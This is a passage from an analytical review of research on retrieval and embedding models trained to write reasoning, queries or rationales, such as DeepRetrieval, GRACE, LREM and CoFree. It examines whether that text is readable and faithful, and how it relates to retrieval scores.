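A doctor could tell from this query which drug the search is about and what kind of study it will return. The question never mentioned randomised trials, but the term probably helps because systematic reviews of treatments mostly cite them. If so, the model has learned something about how the lists of correct papers were compiled. The four alternatives are harder to explain. A paper about DDAVP will usually mention desmopressin, which makes the other three terms nearly redundant, and "anticoagulant" is an odd choice because desmopressin helps blood clot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's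 query is much easier to read, with one bracket for surgery, one for the drug and one for transfusion.

Another example shows a wider gap between how a query reads and what it does. The task was to find evidence on Wikipedia about the claim "Ron Dennis is unemployed" using BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. GPT-4o wrote the name once, followed by nine expressions for being out of work, and got pages about unemployment. DeepRetrieval wrote "Ron Dennis IS-A person AND Ron Dennis IS-A employed", then OR, then the same text with "unemployed" in place of "employed", and the page about Ron Dennis came first.

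This query's logic adds almost nothing to the name, because it covers anyone called Ron Dennis whether he has a job or not. It also has an extra closing bracket. But as a list of keywords, the query contains the name four times, which probably outweighed the words about employment.

This resembles the pragmatic drift that Lazaridou and colleagues found, where a message worked differently for the trained listener than for a person. But BM25's ranking formula is public, so someone who knows it can work out why the query succeeds.

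DeepRetrieval worded its queries differently for other retrievers. For retrievers that compare embeddings, the prompt tells the model to keep the original question and expand it only where that would help. In one example, DeepRetrieval returned the question "Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson?" unchanged. GPT-4o rewrote it as a list of things to look up, and both people's pages dropped out of the top ten results.

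The search engine doesn't fully determine the style of the queries. When Jiang and colleagues trained a Llama model on the PubMed task, it achieved similar recall to the Qwen model with much shorter queries. Readers therefore can't assume that every term in a long query improves recall.

The thinking section doesn't always make the query easier to understand either. In one of the database examples, the question asks for the titles of books that are not "Poet". DeepRetrieval correctly selects books whose type is anything other than "Poet". But the plan in its thinking section is to "filter out the books where the Type column does not match" that value, which, taken literally, would remove the books it should keep. GPT-4o's thinking is about twice as long and describes its query accurately, but the query checks the title instead of the type and returns nothing. This is only one example, but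 it shows that a better query can come with a less accurate explanation.

### Answers slipped in from memory

DeepRetrieval's queries sometimes contain the answer to the question, which Jiang and colleagues call knowledge injection. This happened in tasks where the model has to find a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer to a factual question, and the reward depends on how high the first such passage ranks. If the question is who wrote the music for the new Blade Runner film, adding "Hans Zimmer" to the query makes it easier to find a passage that mentions him.

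To measure this, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check each query for answers that the model could not have taken from the question. Claude also wrote a version of the query without those answers, and the researchers ran both versions.

| Question set | Queries with an injected answer | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | 22.1% | Results stayed fairly strong |
| TriviaQA | 41.5% | Results dropped sharply |
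| SQuAD | 4.6% | Little change |

The paper's appendix gives higher rates (33.4%, 56.9% and 10.5%), and Jiang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The three sets rank in the same order in both places.

The DeepRetrieval paper describes this as adaptive behaviour, since the model injects answers most where doing so helps most. That may be right, but the model may also know more of the TriviaQA answers. The rates alone don't show how much of the behaviour came from training.

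An injected answer shows the reader what the model already believed, but it can also mislead. The query looks like an open search when it is a check on a guess, and the passages it returns will tend to contain that guess, so the results may seem to support it even if it is wrong. If the thinking section included "I think it was Hans Zimmer, so I'll look for him", the reader would know that the query tests a guess. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how often the thinking section discloses a guess.

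### Rewriting questions for another model

The tool that reads the text can also be a language model. In *Rewrite What Matters*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to rewrite questions written in many languages before a second, frozen model answers them. The first model is rewarded when the second answers correctly. It rewrites each question in three rounds, which deal with language, structure and meaning. In each round it writes a short thinking note, picks an operation, such as full translation into English, from a fixed list, and produces a new version of the question.

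This raised accuracy on a multilingual set of school mathematics problems from 65.2% to 73.9%. The fixed list was essential. When Qi and colleagues let the model rewrite freely, training collapsed and accuracy was 64.9%, slightly lower than with no rewriting.

Qi and colleagues measured how the questions changed, but not how the thinking notes did. The rewritten questions were a little longer, averaging 193 tokens compared with 172, while the frozen model's answers fell from 507 tokens to 218. They suspect that clearer questions need less exploration. If so, a trace can get shorter because its input improved, even if the model that writes it isn't trained.

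The rewritten questions mostly kept their meaning. More than 95% had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the originals, but only 89% kept all their numbers, even though the prompt included an instruction to preserve them. Some of these losses may be harmless, such as a numeral turning into a word. But a mathematics problem that loses a number can become impossible to solve while its embedding barely changes.

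The rewriter also worked with five models it had not trained with. Accuracy with one of them, Mistral 7B, rose from 20.0% to 44.1%. A private code would be unlikely to transfer this well, so the rewritten text evidently kept a meaning other models could use. Qi and colleagues did not test the text with human readers.

One worked example shows how a readable note can still mislead. In a Chinese problem, a mother called Emily has several children, one of them called Amy. In the first round, the model translates both names as "Emily". In its third-round thinking note, it writes that the question uses "Emily" for both the mother and a child, and it changes the child's name to Amy. The correction is right, but the note doesn't mention that the model's own translation introduced the error.

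## GRACE and similar systems: rationales turned into search vectors

DeepRetrieval's thinking can affect the search only by changing the query. In an embedding model that writes rationales, the rationale itself helps determine the search vector, so training can reward wordings that produce better vectors.

Sun and colleagues built GRACE on this idea and claim a second benefit, that its rationales are transparent. Users of an ordinary embedding model can't read its vectors to find out why it treats two texts as similar, whereas GRACE's users can at least read its rationales. There is fairly good evidence that the approach produces better vectors, but much less that the rationales explain them.

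### How GRACE rewards a rationale

GRACE writes a rationale for each text, whether query or document, without access to the texts it will be compared with. The vector is an average over the text and its rationale, excluding the instructions.

During training, the model writes eight rationales for a document that is relevant to the query, and one each for the query and the irrelevant documents. Each of the eight gives the relevant document a slightly different vector. The reward for rationale *k* is

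$$R_k = \frac{1}{10}\left[\mathrm{sim}(q,d^+_k) - \sum_{d^-}\mathrm{sim}(q,d^-) + 0.2\,C_k - 0.2\,H\right]$$

*C*, the consistency term, is the average similarity between this version of the document's vector and the other seven. *H*, the hard-negative term, is the average similarity between this query and the documents relevant to other queries in the batch, using the closest version of each document. A rationale that reaches the 2,048-token limit without finishing gets −1 instead.

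The example below uses invented similarities and three rationales instead of eight. The only irrelevant document has a similarity of 0.40 to the query, and *H* is 0.50.

| | Rationale A | Rationale B | Rationale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of document to query | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Reward | 0.047 | 0.038 | 0.027 |
| Advantage (reward minus mean) | +0.0097 | +0.0007 | −0.0103 |

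Training makes A more likely and C less likely, and hardly affects B.

If the irrelevant document's similarity rises from 0.40 to 0.70, all three rewards drop by 0.03, but so does their mean, so the advantages stay the same. *H* also cancels out, because it has the same value for every rationale in the group. Under the published formulas, irrelevant documents can therefore influence the choice between rationales only when one of them overruns the length limit. Training favours wording that brings a document closer to its query, without rewarding wording that distinguishes it from similar documents. Sun and colleagues report that performance was more sensitive to the weight on *H* than to the weight on consistency. This is hard to reconcile with the formulas, so their code may calculate *H* differently.

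### Gains over plain contrastive training

Sun and colleagues tested four small models on MTEB, a collection of 56 datasets covering search, clustering, classification and other uses of embeddings.

| Average MTEB score | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no rationale | 30.33 | 39.34 | 44.12 | 45.49 |
| Untrained, with rationale | 32.92 | 41.54 | 46.59 | 46.87 |
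| Plain contrastive training | 43.21 | 47.39 | 52.10 | 54.34 |
| GRACE | 45.48 | 48.49 | 54.74 | 56.64 |

The paper's headline gain of 11.5% is an average of 11.5 points over the untrained models. Plain contrastive training, which uses no rationales, accounts for about 9.4 of those points. GRACE beats it by 2.3 points on the 4B model and by about two points on average across all four models.

GRACE also preserves the model's other abilities. On six tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming, the 4B model averaged 60.73 before training and 61.13 after GRACE. After plain contrastive training it averaged 8.51 and scored zero on five of the six. Gong and colleagues start from this loss of writing ability in their work on reasoning collapse.

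GRACE trains the model only by adjusting the probability of the rationale's tokens, with no separate contrastive loss on the vectors. The vectors could improve because the rationales get better, or because the same updates change how the model processes any text. Testing the trained model without rationales would help separate these effects, but Sun and colleagues do not report that test.

### What GRACE's rationales contain

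GRACE's rationales get longer during training, unlike DeepRetrieval's thinking. For example, its rationale for a BBC page introducing a timeline of British prime ministers grows from 480 tokens before training to 562 by step 200, 824 by step 600 and 1,051 by step 1,000.

The first version describes the page as an interactive timeline with short biographies. The last version traces the office back to Robert Walpole, discusses the prime minister's powers and their limits, and mentions changing gender roles.

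Sun and colleagues interpret the growth as a sign of denser information and more explicit reasoning, but they measured only length. The averaging could also explain the growth. The document's words are fixed, so a simple way for the model to change the vector is to write a longer rationale. For a document of 500 tokens, a rationale of 480 tokens makes up about half of the average, and one of 1,051 tokens makes up about two thirds.

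Much of the extra text may contribute little. When Sun and colleagues limited how much the model could write, they found diminishing returns beyond about 256 tokens, a quarter of the length of that last rationale.

The rationale is also an odd sort of explanation. For a query asking which country Machu Picchu is in, it answers Peru and adds the altitude, the year 1911 and the site's UNESCO status. These facts probably bring the query closer to encyclopedia articles about Machu Picchu. This is the same kind of knowledge injection as in DeepRetrieval's queries, and if the model gets the country wrong, the error goes into the vector.

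People can read GRACE's rationales, but the step from rationale to vector is as opaque as in any other embedding model. To explain why a document ranked first, someone would have to compare its rationale with the query's and guess which of several hundred words made the two vectors similar. Neither rationale mentions the other text, and the averaging doesn't show which words mattered.

Sun and colleagues support the claim of transparency with a few examples like these. They report no test with human or model readers. A simple test would be to show people the rationales for a query and for ten documents, and ask them which document GRACE ranks first.

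### Rationales written with the answer in view

A rationale can also make the model rely less on the query. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Guided Embeddings*, found this problem in a model that searches with images as well as text. A query might be a photo of boats and a question about their shape, with possible answers as the candidates.

A larger model wrote the training rationales. It received both the query and the correct match, with instructions to check its reasoning against the match without mentioning the match. The smaller model learned to imitate these rationales through supervised fine-tuning, without any reward based on their wording, while a contrastive loss trained it to produce vectors.

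The larger model's rationale is already in the input, but using it in the contrastive training too can teach the smaller model a shortcut. The rationale contains information about the correct match, so the smaller model can learn to match the rationale to the target and ignore the query. This shortcut fails at test time, when the smaller model has to write its own rationale.

Liu and colleagues confirmed this by pairing each rationale and its correct match with the wrong query. The contrastive loss still fell. It did not fall when they kept the right query and rationale but changed the match.

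The shortcut lowered accuracy at finding news photos from their captions. A model trained on the larger model's rationales put the correct photo first 46.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for one trained without rationales. When the smaller model wrote its own new rationale at each contrastive step, the figure rose to 71.5%.

This fix removes the leak, but the smaller model still learns its style from text written with knowledge of the answer. In its rationale for the boats, the model writes that they resemble small cars and ends by "confirming the answer 'cars'", although it was never given an answer. A reader who didn't know how the model was trained could mistake this guess for a checked answer.

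### Training with rationales and then leaving them out

The finished model can write a rationale or produce a vector directly. Liu and colleagues compared both modes with a model trained without rationales, scoring each by the percentage of queries for which it ranked the correct candidate first.

| | Classification | Questions about images | Retrieval | Locating objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
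| Trained without rationales | 58.5 | 61.8 | 63.3 | 82.3 | 63.7 |
| Trained with rationales, none written at test time | 62.8 | 64.3 | 63.3 | 83.7 | 65.7 |
| Trained with rationales, one written at test time | 62.9 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 84.5 | 67.4 |

The model keeps just over half of the overall gain when it doesn't write a rationale. It keeps almost all of the gain on classification, so the rationale is close to redundant there, but none of the gain on retrieval.

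In the second row, there is no rationale text, so anything the model gained from rationale training must be in its parameters. Practice in describing images may have taught it to pick out useful features. It may also have protected general abilities that contrastive training would otherwise erode. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, but either way, the model nearly always didn't need the rationale that a user reads for a classification.

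A good rationale can even point to a different result from the one the model returns. In one failure that Liu and colleagues describe, the question asks for the profession of a man standing near a tennis net. The rationale correctly identifies him as a professional athlete, so a reader would expect the correct answer, "athlete", but the model retrieves "coach". Liu and colleagues suggest that the vector also carries information from the original image and question, which can outweigh the rationale.

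Rationales can also make search results worse. By default, the system writes them only for queries and converts the candidates directly into vectors. When Liu and colleagues added rationales to the candidates as well, the share of correct first results rose from 53.8% to 56.3% in a search for photos on the COCO dataset, but fell from 75.1% to 69.9% in a search for captions. Captions contain little information, so the model invented details.

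### LREM: keywords by design

In *Large Reasoning Embedding Models*, Tang, Lv and colleagues (2025) designed their rationales for the retriever from the start. Their system, LREM, has handled product searches on China's largest e-commerce platform since August 2025. Its trace is a list of keywords, which training limits to 16 tokens because shoppers won't wait for paragraphs of reasoning. Even these short lists raise the average retrieval time from 15 to 50 milliseconds.

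A larger model produced the first examples in two steps. For the query "La Mer dupe", a request for a cheaper substitute for a luxury face cream, it first wrote a full explanation that named ingredients that could give similar benefits, recommended products with a reason for each, and noted that La Mer's proprietary ingredient has no direct equivalent. It then extracted the keywords to form the final trace, "Winona, Proya, The Ordinary, SkinCeuticals, Runbaiyan, HBN".

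The list shows which brands the search will favour but leaves out every reason for choosing them. SkinCeuticals, which the explanation described as a premium option, now looks the same as the budget brands.

Tang and colleagues also selected examples by their value to a retriever. They ran each search with and without the keywords, discarded queries where the keywords made no difference, and kept only the newly found products that another model judged relevant. LREM first learned to imitate these lists. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then rewarded it for three things:

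| Part of the reward | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 if the output follows the required structure, otherwise 0 | 0.5 |
| Length | 1 if the trace has at most 16 tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy | 1 − log(rank) / log(*N*) | 1.0 |

The rank is the correct product's position among the *N* products in the batch. With 256 products, first place gives an accuracy score of 1, 16th place gives 0.5 and last place gives 0. Each product ranked above the correct one lowers this score, so here, unlike with GRACE's published formulas, training favours words that separate the correct product from the others.

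The reward changed the lists LREM wrote. Before reinforcement learning, its list for "Japanese Pilot Pen Alternative" was "Pilot Alternative, Inexpensive", which only restates the request. Afterward, it was "M&G, Deli, Zebra", three rival brands. The second list is harder for a stranger to understand, but its words are likely to appear in product titles.

The keywords helped only after reinforcement learning. On a test set of mostly difficult queries, a standard embedding model searched about 77 million products and found 32.52% of the correct ones in its top 6,000 results. LREM found 32.45% after imitation alone and 34.78% after reinforcement learning.

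Tang and colleagues then replaced the finished model's keywords with other text, a test that Sun and colleagues do not report for GRACE.

| Text in place of the trace | Correct products found (%) |
|---|---|
| LREM's own keywords | 34.78 |
| The query, repeated | 32.54 |
| Nothing | 31.59 |
| Random tokens | 30.16 |

This is good evidence that the keywords are causally important to LREM's results. But some of the benefit is unrelated to reasoning, since repeating the query recovers about 30% of what the model loses when the trace is empty. Tang and colleagues attribute this to one-way attention. The model processes each word with access only to earlier words, so a second copy lets it process the beginning of the query in light of the end.

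Without a trace, LREM does slightly worse than the standard model, whereas the image model of Liu and colleagues still beats its baseline. This may be because a photo already contains most of what its rationale describes, while the words "La Mer dupe" don't include the names of any substitutes. LREM may have learned those names, but it seems to need to generate them before they affect the vector.

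Results improved when Tang and colleagues raised the limit on list length from 16 to 32 tokens, then declined at 48 and 64. They suggest that long lists become less relevant to the query. Under GRACE's reward, rationales grew past 1,000 tokens, so the best length evidently depends on the system and the kind of text it writes.

Human evaluators compared LREM's search results with those of the existing system, but they did not evaluate its traces. On 2,000 live queries, they preferred LREM's products by margins of 5% to 16%, depending on the type of query. Nobody tested whether shoppers could tell from the keywords why a product appeared.

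### Whether better retrieval means better thinking

All these systems use retrieval results to select or reward their reasoning, or to judge whether it helps. *Integrating Chain-of-Thought into Generative Retrieval* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption explicitly: "the quality of thought directly manifests in retrieval outcomes". If this is true, a retrieval score could replace expensive human ratings of the reasoning.

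Their system, ThinkGR, retrieves a document by writing out its identifier, a short fact such as "Nicole and Natalie, artist, Nina Sky", instead of using vectors. This suits questions that need several documents, because the model can alternate between thoughts and identifiers. While the model writes an identifier, the software permits only continuations that match a real document's identifier.

ThinkGR was first trained to imitate example outputs, then trained on its own outputs, which were labeled by their retrieval results. An output was labeled desirable if it retrieved exactly the right documents and undesirable if it found fewer than half of them, and the thoughts were not scored separately.

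Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that writes only identifiers. The table gives the average share of correct documents each version found on four sets of questions.

| Recall (%) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | MoreHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | 76.09 | 93.19 | 63.98 | 80.50 |
| Without thoughts | 69.86 | 93.01 | 53.23 | 78.00 |

Thoughts clearly help on MuSiQue, by almost 11 points. On 2WikiMultiHopQA the difference is only 0.18 points, so recall above 93% is almost no evidence of the quality of the thoughts there.

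Zhang and colleagues point out that HotpotQA questions share many phrases with the correct documents, so a retriever can succeed by matching words. They found that 19% of four-word sequences overlapped, compared with 4% in MuSiQue. They say this is why ThinkGR loses to two other systems on HotpotQA. The overlap also weakens their assumption, since a model could write poor thoughts on these questions and still retrieve the right documents.

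A model can also write a good thought and then retrieve the wrong facts. In one example, the question asks about the band behind the album *Nicole and Natalie*. ThinkGR first writes that it needs to identify the band, then retrieves the fact that the artist is Nina Sky. The version trained only to imitate examples starts with the same thought, but retrieves the album's release date and facts about a television programme called *Working Lunch*. It then continues as if it could find out from the programme who the band was named after.

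The first thought is equally sensible in both outputs, and the mistake is in the choice of identifiers. If the failed output had been a training sample, the sensible thought would have been labelled undesirable along with the rest of the output. Over many samples, training favours thoughts that tend to come before correct identifiers. Such thoughts are useful to the model, but Zhang and colleagues never had anyone rate them separately, so we can't tell from the retrieval scores whether they are also clear or accurate.

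## CoFree: measuring the collapse of reasoning text in embedding models

Gong and colleagues measured the quality of their model's reasoning separately from its search results. Their system, CoFree, writes a short passage of reasoning for each query and document, then computes a vector from the original text and the reasoning together. They checked the reasoning for repetition, gave it to other search models, and had language models grade it, but none of these tests used human readers.

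CoFree divides reasoning collapse into generation collapse, where the output is empty, garbled or stuck in a loop, and semantic collapse, where the output is fluent but doesn't help separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Its example of semantic collapse is reasoning that confuses coral reefs with the Coral Reef Casino because the names share words. Semantic collapse is easier to miss because the sentences look normal.

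### How a model loses its writing

Shen and Macdonald (2026), in *GEM*, show generation collapse in an ordinary chat model. They trained one copy of the model to describe what a searcher wants and then produce a vector, using one loss for the writing and a contrastive loss for the vector. They trained a second copy on the same data with the contrastive loss alone. They then gave both copies a query that quotes a line about a flower blooming again and requests similar poems.

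GEM, the version with both losses, wrote a tidy paragraph about renewal and the kind of poem that would fit. The other copy, which had trained for only 500 steps, began sensibly with a poem's title and some criteria, but then listed phrases such as "daily bloom, resilience, natural cycles" and repeated the list until it reached the length limit.

The model could no longer write, but its vectors still worked well for search. When Shen and Macdonald gave it GEM's reasoning to read, it scored 30.0 on BRIGHT, a set of 12 search tasks that require reasoning beyond matching words, while GEM itself scored 29.1. (Both figures are nDCG for the first ten results, on a scale of 0 to 100, as are the scores below unless stated otherwise.) Anyone who supplied the reasoning from elsewhere and looked only at the search results would therefore have preferred this model to GEM.

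### Stage one: teaching the model to write again

The larger of the two CoFree models, CoFree-4B, starts from Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a model already specialised for embeddings. The first training stage therefore has to restore its ability to generate text without degrading its embeddings.

A much larger model wrote the example reasoning. For queries, it was instructed to complete fragments and state the searcher's intention, so "battery life" might become "What is the battery life of this device?" For documents, it stated the bare facts and removed filler. It received each text on its own, which avoids the leak that Liu and colleagues found when a teacher model was given the correct match.

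A filter then removed examples where the reasoning lowered the similarity between a query and its relevant document too much. The rule was lenient, so an example with a similarity of 0.80 without reasoning stayed if it was at least 0.72 with reasoning. The filter also ignored irrelevant documents, so generic text that brought everything closer together could pass.

The loss for this stage has three terms:

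$$L = L_{\mathrm{LM}} + L_{\mathrm{CL}} + 40\,L_{\mathrm{RG}}$$

The first term trains the model to reproduce the example reasoning, and the second is a contrastive loss on vectors computed with that reasoning included. The third, an anchor, measures the squared distance between the model's vector for a text with reasoning and the vector that a frozen copy of the starting model produces for the text alone. For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.99 gives a squared distance of 0.02, or a loss of 0.8 after multiplying by the term's weight of 40. The anchor protects what the model already did well but also limits how far the reasoning can move the vector.

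Stage one improved average search scores only with the anchor. Gong and colleagues averaged scores over 22 search datasets, 10 from MTEB and the 12 in BRIGHT. The starting model, which used no reasoning, scored 38.0, and the model after stage one scored 39.9. Without the anchor, the model after stage one scored 37.1 with reasoning, which was worse than the starting model. A version trained on the same queries and documents with only a contrastive loss, and no reasoning, scored 32.6.

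To measure generation collapse, three language models from different families judged whether each output was degenerate, meaning empty, unreadable or mechanically repetitive. Each judge labelled more than 99.9% of the outputs degenerate before stage one, and between 2.8% and 3.9% afterwards.

A simple measure of repetition is consistent with the judges' assessments. The share of four-token sequences that repeat an earlier one in the same output fell from 99.37% to 3.32%. In an output of 2,048 tokens, the maximum in this test, 99.37% would mean only about 13 distinct sequences, so the typical output before training was one short phrase repeated over and over.

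The starting rate describes a model that had already lost its ability to write before Gong and colleagues began, so the drop measures how well they repaired it. The starting rate doesn't estimate how often collapse occurs when someone trains an ordinary chat model to reason and embed together.

### Stage two: one reward for the vector and one for the text

The second stage uses GRPO. For each query, the model samples eight passages of reasoning. The first reward is the similarity of the query's vector to a relevant document minus its similarity to an irrelevant one. The second reward comes from a reranker, a model that reads a query and a document together and scores the document's relevance. The reranker receives the texts with their reasoning attached, and the reward is its score for the relevant document minus its score for the irrelevant one.

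Gong and colleagues use this difference, or margin, because a plain relevance score would be easy to exploit. In an example with invented scores, a query asks what coral reefs need to survive, and the irrelevant document is about the casino. Given the vague reasoning "information about Coral Reef, its features and surroundings", the reranker scores the reef document 0.8 and the casino document 0.7. Given reasoning that mentions water temperature and algae, it scores them 0.8 and 0.2. Rewarding only the relevant document's score would give both samples of reasoning 0.8, whereas the margin gives the vague one 0.1 and the specific one 0.6.

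Unlike the reward in GRACE's published formulas, this margin can favour text that distinguishes the two documents, because changing the query's reasoning changes both documents' scores.

Neither reward measures whether a person could follow the text. The example reasoning in stage one indirectly protects readability to some extent, as does a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the writing it learned there. The resulting text is short, averaging 39 tokens on the MTEB datasets and 66 on BRIGHT.

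Reinforcement learning raised CoFree-4B's score from 39.9 to 40.8, a smaller gain than the first stage had brought.

### Search-R3 and UME-R1

Gong and colleagues compare CoFree with two earlier systems that reward reasoning only through the final vector, apart from checks on format.

*Search-R3* (Gui, 2025) trains a chat model to write an analysis of each query, with key terms, synonyms and related topics, and then produce a vector. It writes no analysis for documents. The reward is higher when the correct document ranks near the top and lower when a misleading one does. The smaller version scored 62.4 on a set of scientific claims without reasoning and 67.2 with it. On a set of programming questions, the two scores differed by 0.1 points.

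Gui also describes a case where reasoning made the search worse. The query was which health care system provides equal access to all citizens, and the correct passage defines universal health care. With reasoning turned on, Search-R3 ranked a passage about arrangements in Singapore, Ireland and Israel above it. Gui attributes this to the influence of specific keywords in the reasoning, such as "Singapore", on the vector, but says it is not necessarily a fault in the model. To me it looks like a mild semantic collapse. The reasoning was still informative, because anyone who found "Singapore" in it would have a good idea why the wrong passage came up.

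*UME-R1* (Lan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) works with images, videos and scanned documents as well as text. Its model writes reasoning and a one-line summary for both the query and the candidate. Training compares the vector for each of the query's samples with the vectors for eight versions of the correct candidate and eight versions of a wrong one. The reward is the share of correct versions among the eight closest, multiplied by the gap between the sample's average similarity to the correct versions and to the wrong ones. If six of the eight closest are correct and the gap is 0.2, the reward is 0.15.

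On 78 tasks, the smaller UME-R1 model averaged 60.1 (a mix of two ranking measures), compared with 52.7 for a model trained without reasoning. UME-R1 still averaged 56.0 when it produced its vectors without writing anything. A little under half of the gain therefore doesn't depend on text a user could read, which is close to what Liu and colleagues found with images. The reinforcement learning stage contributed only one point.

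Lan and colleagues also added reasoning from an outside model to the input of the model trained without reasoning. The score rose by 19.7 points on a set of video clips and fell by 12.3 points on an image search task, so the same pair of models can do much better or much worse depending on the task.

### Testing the text on frozen encoders

Gong and colleagues tested the reasoning text apart from the model that wrote it by giving it to six fixed embedding models, or encoders. Three were general-purpose, and the others were the smaller CoFree model, Search-R3 and UME-R1. Each reasoning system wrote its text once, and all six encoders received the same text.

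Added text could change a vector for reasons unrelated to its content, so there are two controls. Echo adds a second copy of the original text, which tests the effect of repetition. Noise adds as many random tokens as CoFree's reasoning contains, which tests the effect of length. The table gives each encoder's score with nothing added, then the change in points for each kind of added text.

| Encoder | Nothing added | Echo | Noise | CoFree's text | Search-R3's text | UME-R1's text |
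|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma | 33.50 | +0.16 | −1.04 | +2.70 | +1.39 | −5.72 |
| Jina v3 | 30.70 | −0.19 | −2.26 | +2.15 | +0.38 | −5.16 |
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 31.84 | +0.65 | −0.36 | +2.94 | +1.81 | −7.44 |
| Search-R3 | 26.02 | −1.36 | −12.27 | +1.75 | −0.26 | −5.85 |
| CoFree-1.5B | 32.33 | +0.82 | −1.19 | +2.28 | −0.28 | −2.34 |
| UME-R1 | 21.86 | −0.90 | −10.78 | +2.18 | +1.05 | +0.22 |

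CoFree's text raised every encoder's score by 1.75 to 2.94 points and beat both controls each time. This is good evidence that the words carry meaning for other models and aren't a private code, as with the questions that Qi and colleagues' model rewrote.

In the CoFree row, replacing CoFree's own text with random tokens or another system's reasoning lowered the score, so the text matters causally. Repeating the input recovered about a third of the gain, much as it did for LREM. But most of CoFree's improvement doesn't need the text. The smaller model's starting encoder scored 26.9, and the trained model scored 32.33 with no reasoning text and 34.61 with it, so about 70% of the gain remained without reasoning.

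UME-R1's text lowered the scores of five encoders by 2.3 to 7.4 points and raised its own encoder's score by only 0.2. Search-R3's text raised the scores of four of the six encoders but slightly lowered Search-R3's own, which combines a gain on MTEB with a larger loss on BRIGHT.

These results don't prove that UME-R1's reasoning had collapsed. UME-R1 was built and tested for images and video, so a text-only test doesn't cover its main use. The length of its reasoning may also matter. CoFree's smaller model runs 7 to 12 times as fast as UME-R1, which suggests that UME-R1 writes far more, but the noise control matched only the length of CoFree's text. Gong and colleagues warn that a lower score can also mean that the text is poorly suited to an encoder or has pushed useful input past the length limit.

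Results from GEM are another reason to treat a failed transfer to other retrievers as weak evidence that reasoning text is unclear. Shen and Macdonald added GEM's reasoning to the queries of four other retrievers, on searches with detailed instructions about what counts as relevant. Ranking scores fell for three of the four, in one case from 22.4 to 20.2, even though GEM's text is easy to read and GEM itself does well with it. Shen and Macdonald suggest that the other retrievers may not handle reasoning about what to leave out. If an explanation includes an instruction to avoid reservoirs, for example, a retriever that mostly matches topics may rank documents about reservoirs higher.

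### Rerankers and language-model judges

Gong and colleagues ran two more tests for semantic collapse. For the first, they took every query in their benchmarks with one relevant document and had a language model write a misleading document on the same topic. Three rerankers, all different from the one that provided the training reward, then scored both documents with the reasoning attached. Accuracy is how often the relevant document scored higher.

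For the second test, three language models graded the query's reasoning from 1 to 5 without seeing any documents. They judged whether it kept the query's meaning, expanded it reasonably and added specific information, and they were instructed not to reward length or polish. A grade of 3 meant text that was mostly reasonable but added little, and a 4 meant an accurate reading of the query with specific additions.

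| | Reranker accuracy (%) | Qwen judge | GLM judge | Hunyuan judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 47.00 | – | – | – |
| UME-R1 | 43.23 | 2.33 | 3.25 | 3.63 |
| Search-R3 | 46.83 | 2.56 | 4.05 | 3.73 |
| CoFree-1.5B after stage one | 51.30 | – | – | – |
| CoFree-1.5B without the reasoning reward | 50.90 | 3.08 | 3.87 | 3.89 |
| CoFree-1.5B, full training | 64.00 | 3.34 | 4.10 | 4.08 |

The rerankers did worse than chance without reasoning, perhaps because the misleading documents were very good decoys or because rerankers favor text that a language model has written to fit a query. Either way, 64% is a modest score in absolute terms. The comparison with Search-R3 is also uneven. Each system followed its usual procedure, so CoFree had reasoning for both queries and documents, while Search-R3 had it only for queries.

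The comparison between versions of CoFree is fairer because both reinforcement learning runs started from the same model. The version with the reasoning reward scored higher with all three rerankers at every checkpoint. But it was trained on a reranker's scores, so its success with other rerankers is not very surprising. Rerankers may share preferences that have little to do with meaning.

All three judges, which grade the text directly, scored the fully trained version higher, but only by 0.19 to 0.26 points on the five-point scale. Their scores for Search-R3 varied far more, from 2.56 from one judge to 4.05 from another, GLM. GLM rated Search-R3 almost level with the full CoFree model and above the version without the reasoning reward. The Qwen judge gave CoFree its largest lead over Search-R3, but the model that wrote CoFree's example reasoning is also from the Qwen family, so a shared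 bias toward certain wording could explain part of that lead.

### A difference of half a point

Gong and colleagues also removed the reasoning reward from CoFree-4B's training, and its retrieval score fell from 40.8 to 40.3. In the smaller model, the same change lowered reranker accuracy from 64.0% to 50.9%, erasing the entire gain from reinforcement learning on that measure. A developer who tracked only the retrieval score would miss the reward's effect on the text, and might reasonably decide that it wasn't worth the extra computation of running a reranker during training.

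This is the paper's most useful result for anyone who wants to judge reasoning by its downstream score, but it combines figures from two models. The paper reports no reranker accuracy for the larger model without the reward, and no retrieval score for the smaller one. The larger model's text might have deteriorated less than the smaller model's, or the smaller model's retrieval score might have dropped more than the larger model's. The half-point drop in retrieval is also more than half of the 0.9 points that CoFree-4B gained from reinforcement learning, so the retrieval score did weakly reflect the change. Gong and colleagues give no range over repeated runs for these scores, which makes such a small difference hard to interpret.

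Without the reasoning reward, the embedding reward left the text about as discriminating as before. Accuracy went from 51.3% after stage one to 50.9% after 1,000 more steps. In the translation game, by contrast, a reward for good German quickly damaged the English. CoFree had a KL penalty and millions of example passages to start from, and either could account for the difference.

### Who has read the text

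So far the evidence for CoFree comes from the people who built it. They have promised to release the code, data and models so others could repeat the tests. Their company has used CoFree in its shopping search since January 2026, and they report 13.56% more orders in an online trial. That is a reason to trust the retrieval gains, but it isn't evidence about the quality of the reasoning, which shoppers don't see.

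Gong and colleagues mention only one human check of the text, a spot-check of the generated training data, and nobody rated what the finished model writes. The appendices contain the judges' full prompts and detailed scores, but no examples of failed reasoning. The casino example is only a one-sentence illustration, without the passage that confused it with a reef. They also don't report how often reasoning is generic or irrelevant, so we know that average quality rose but not how common semantic collapse was before or after.

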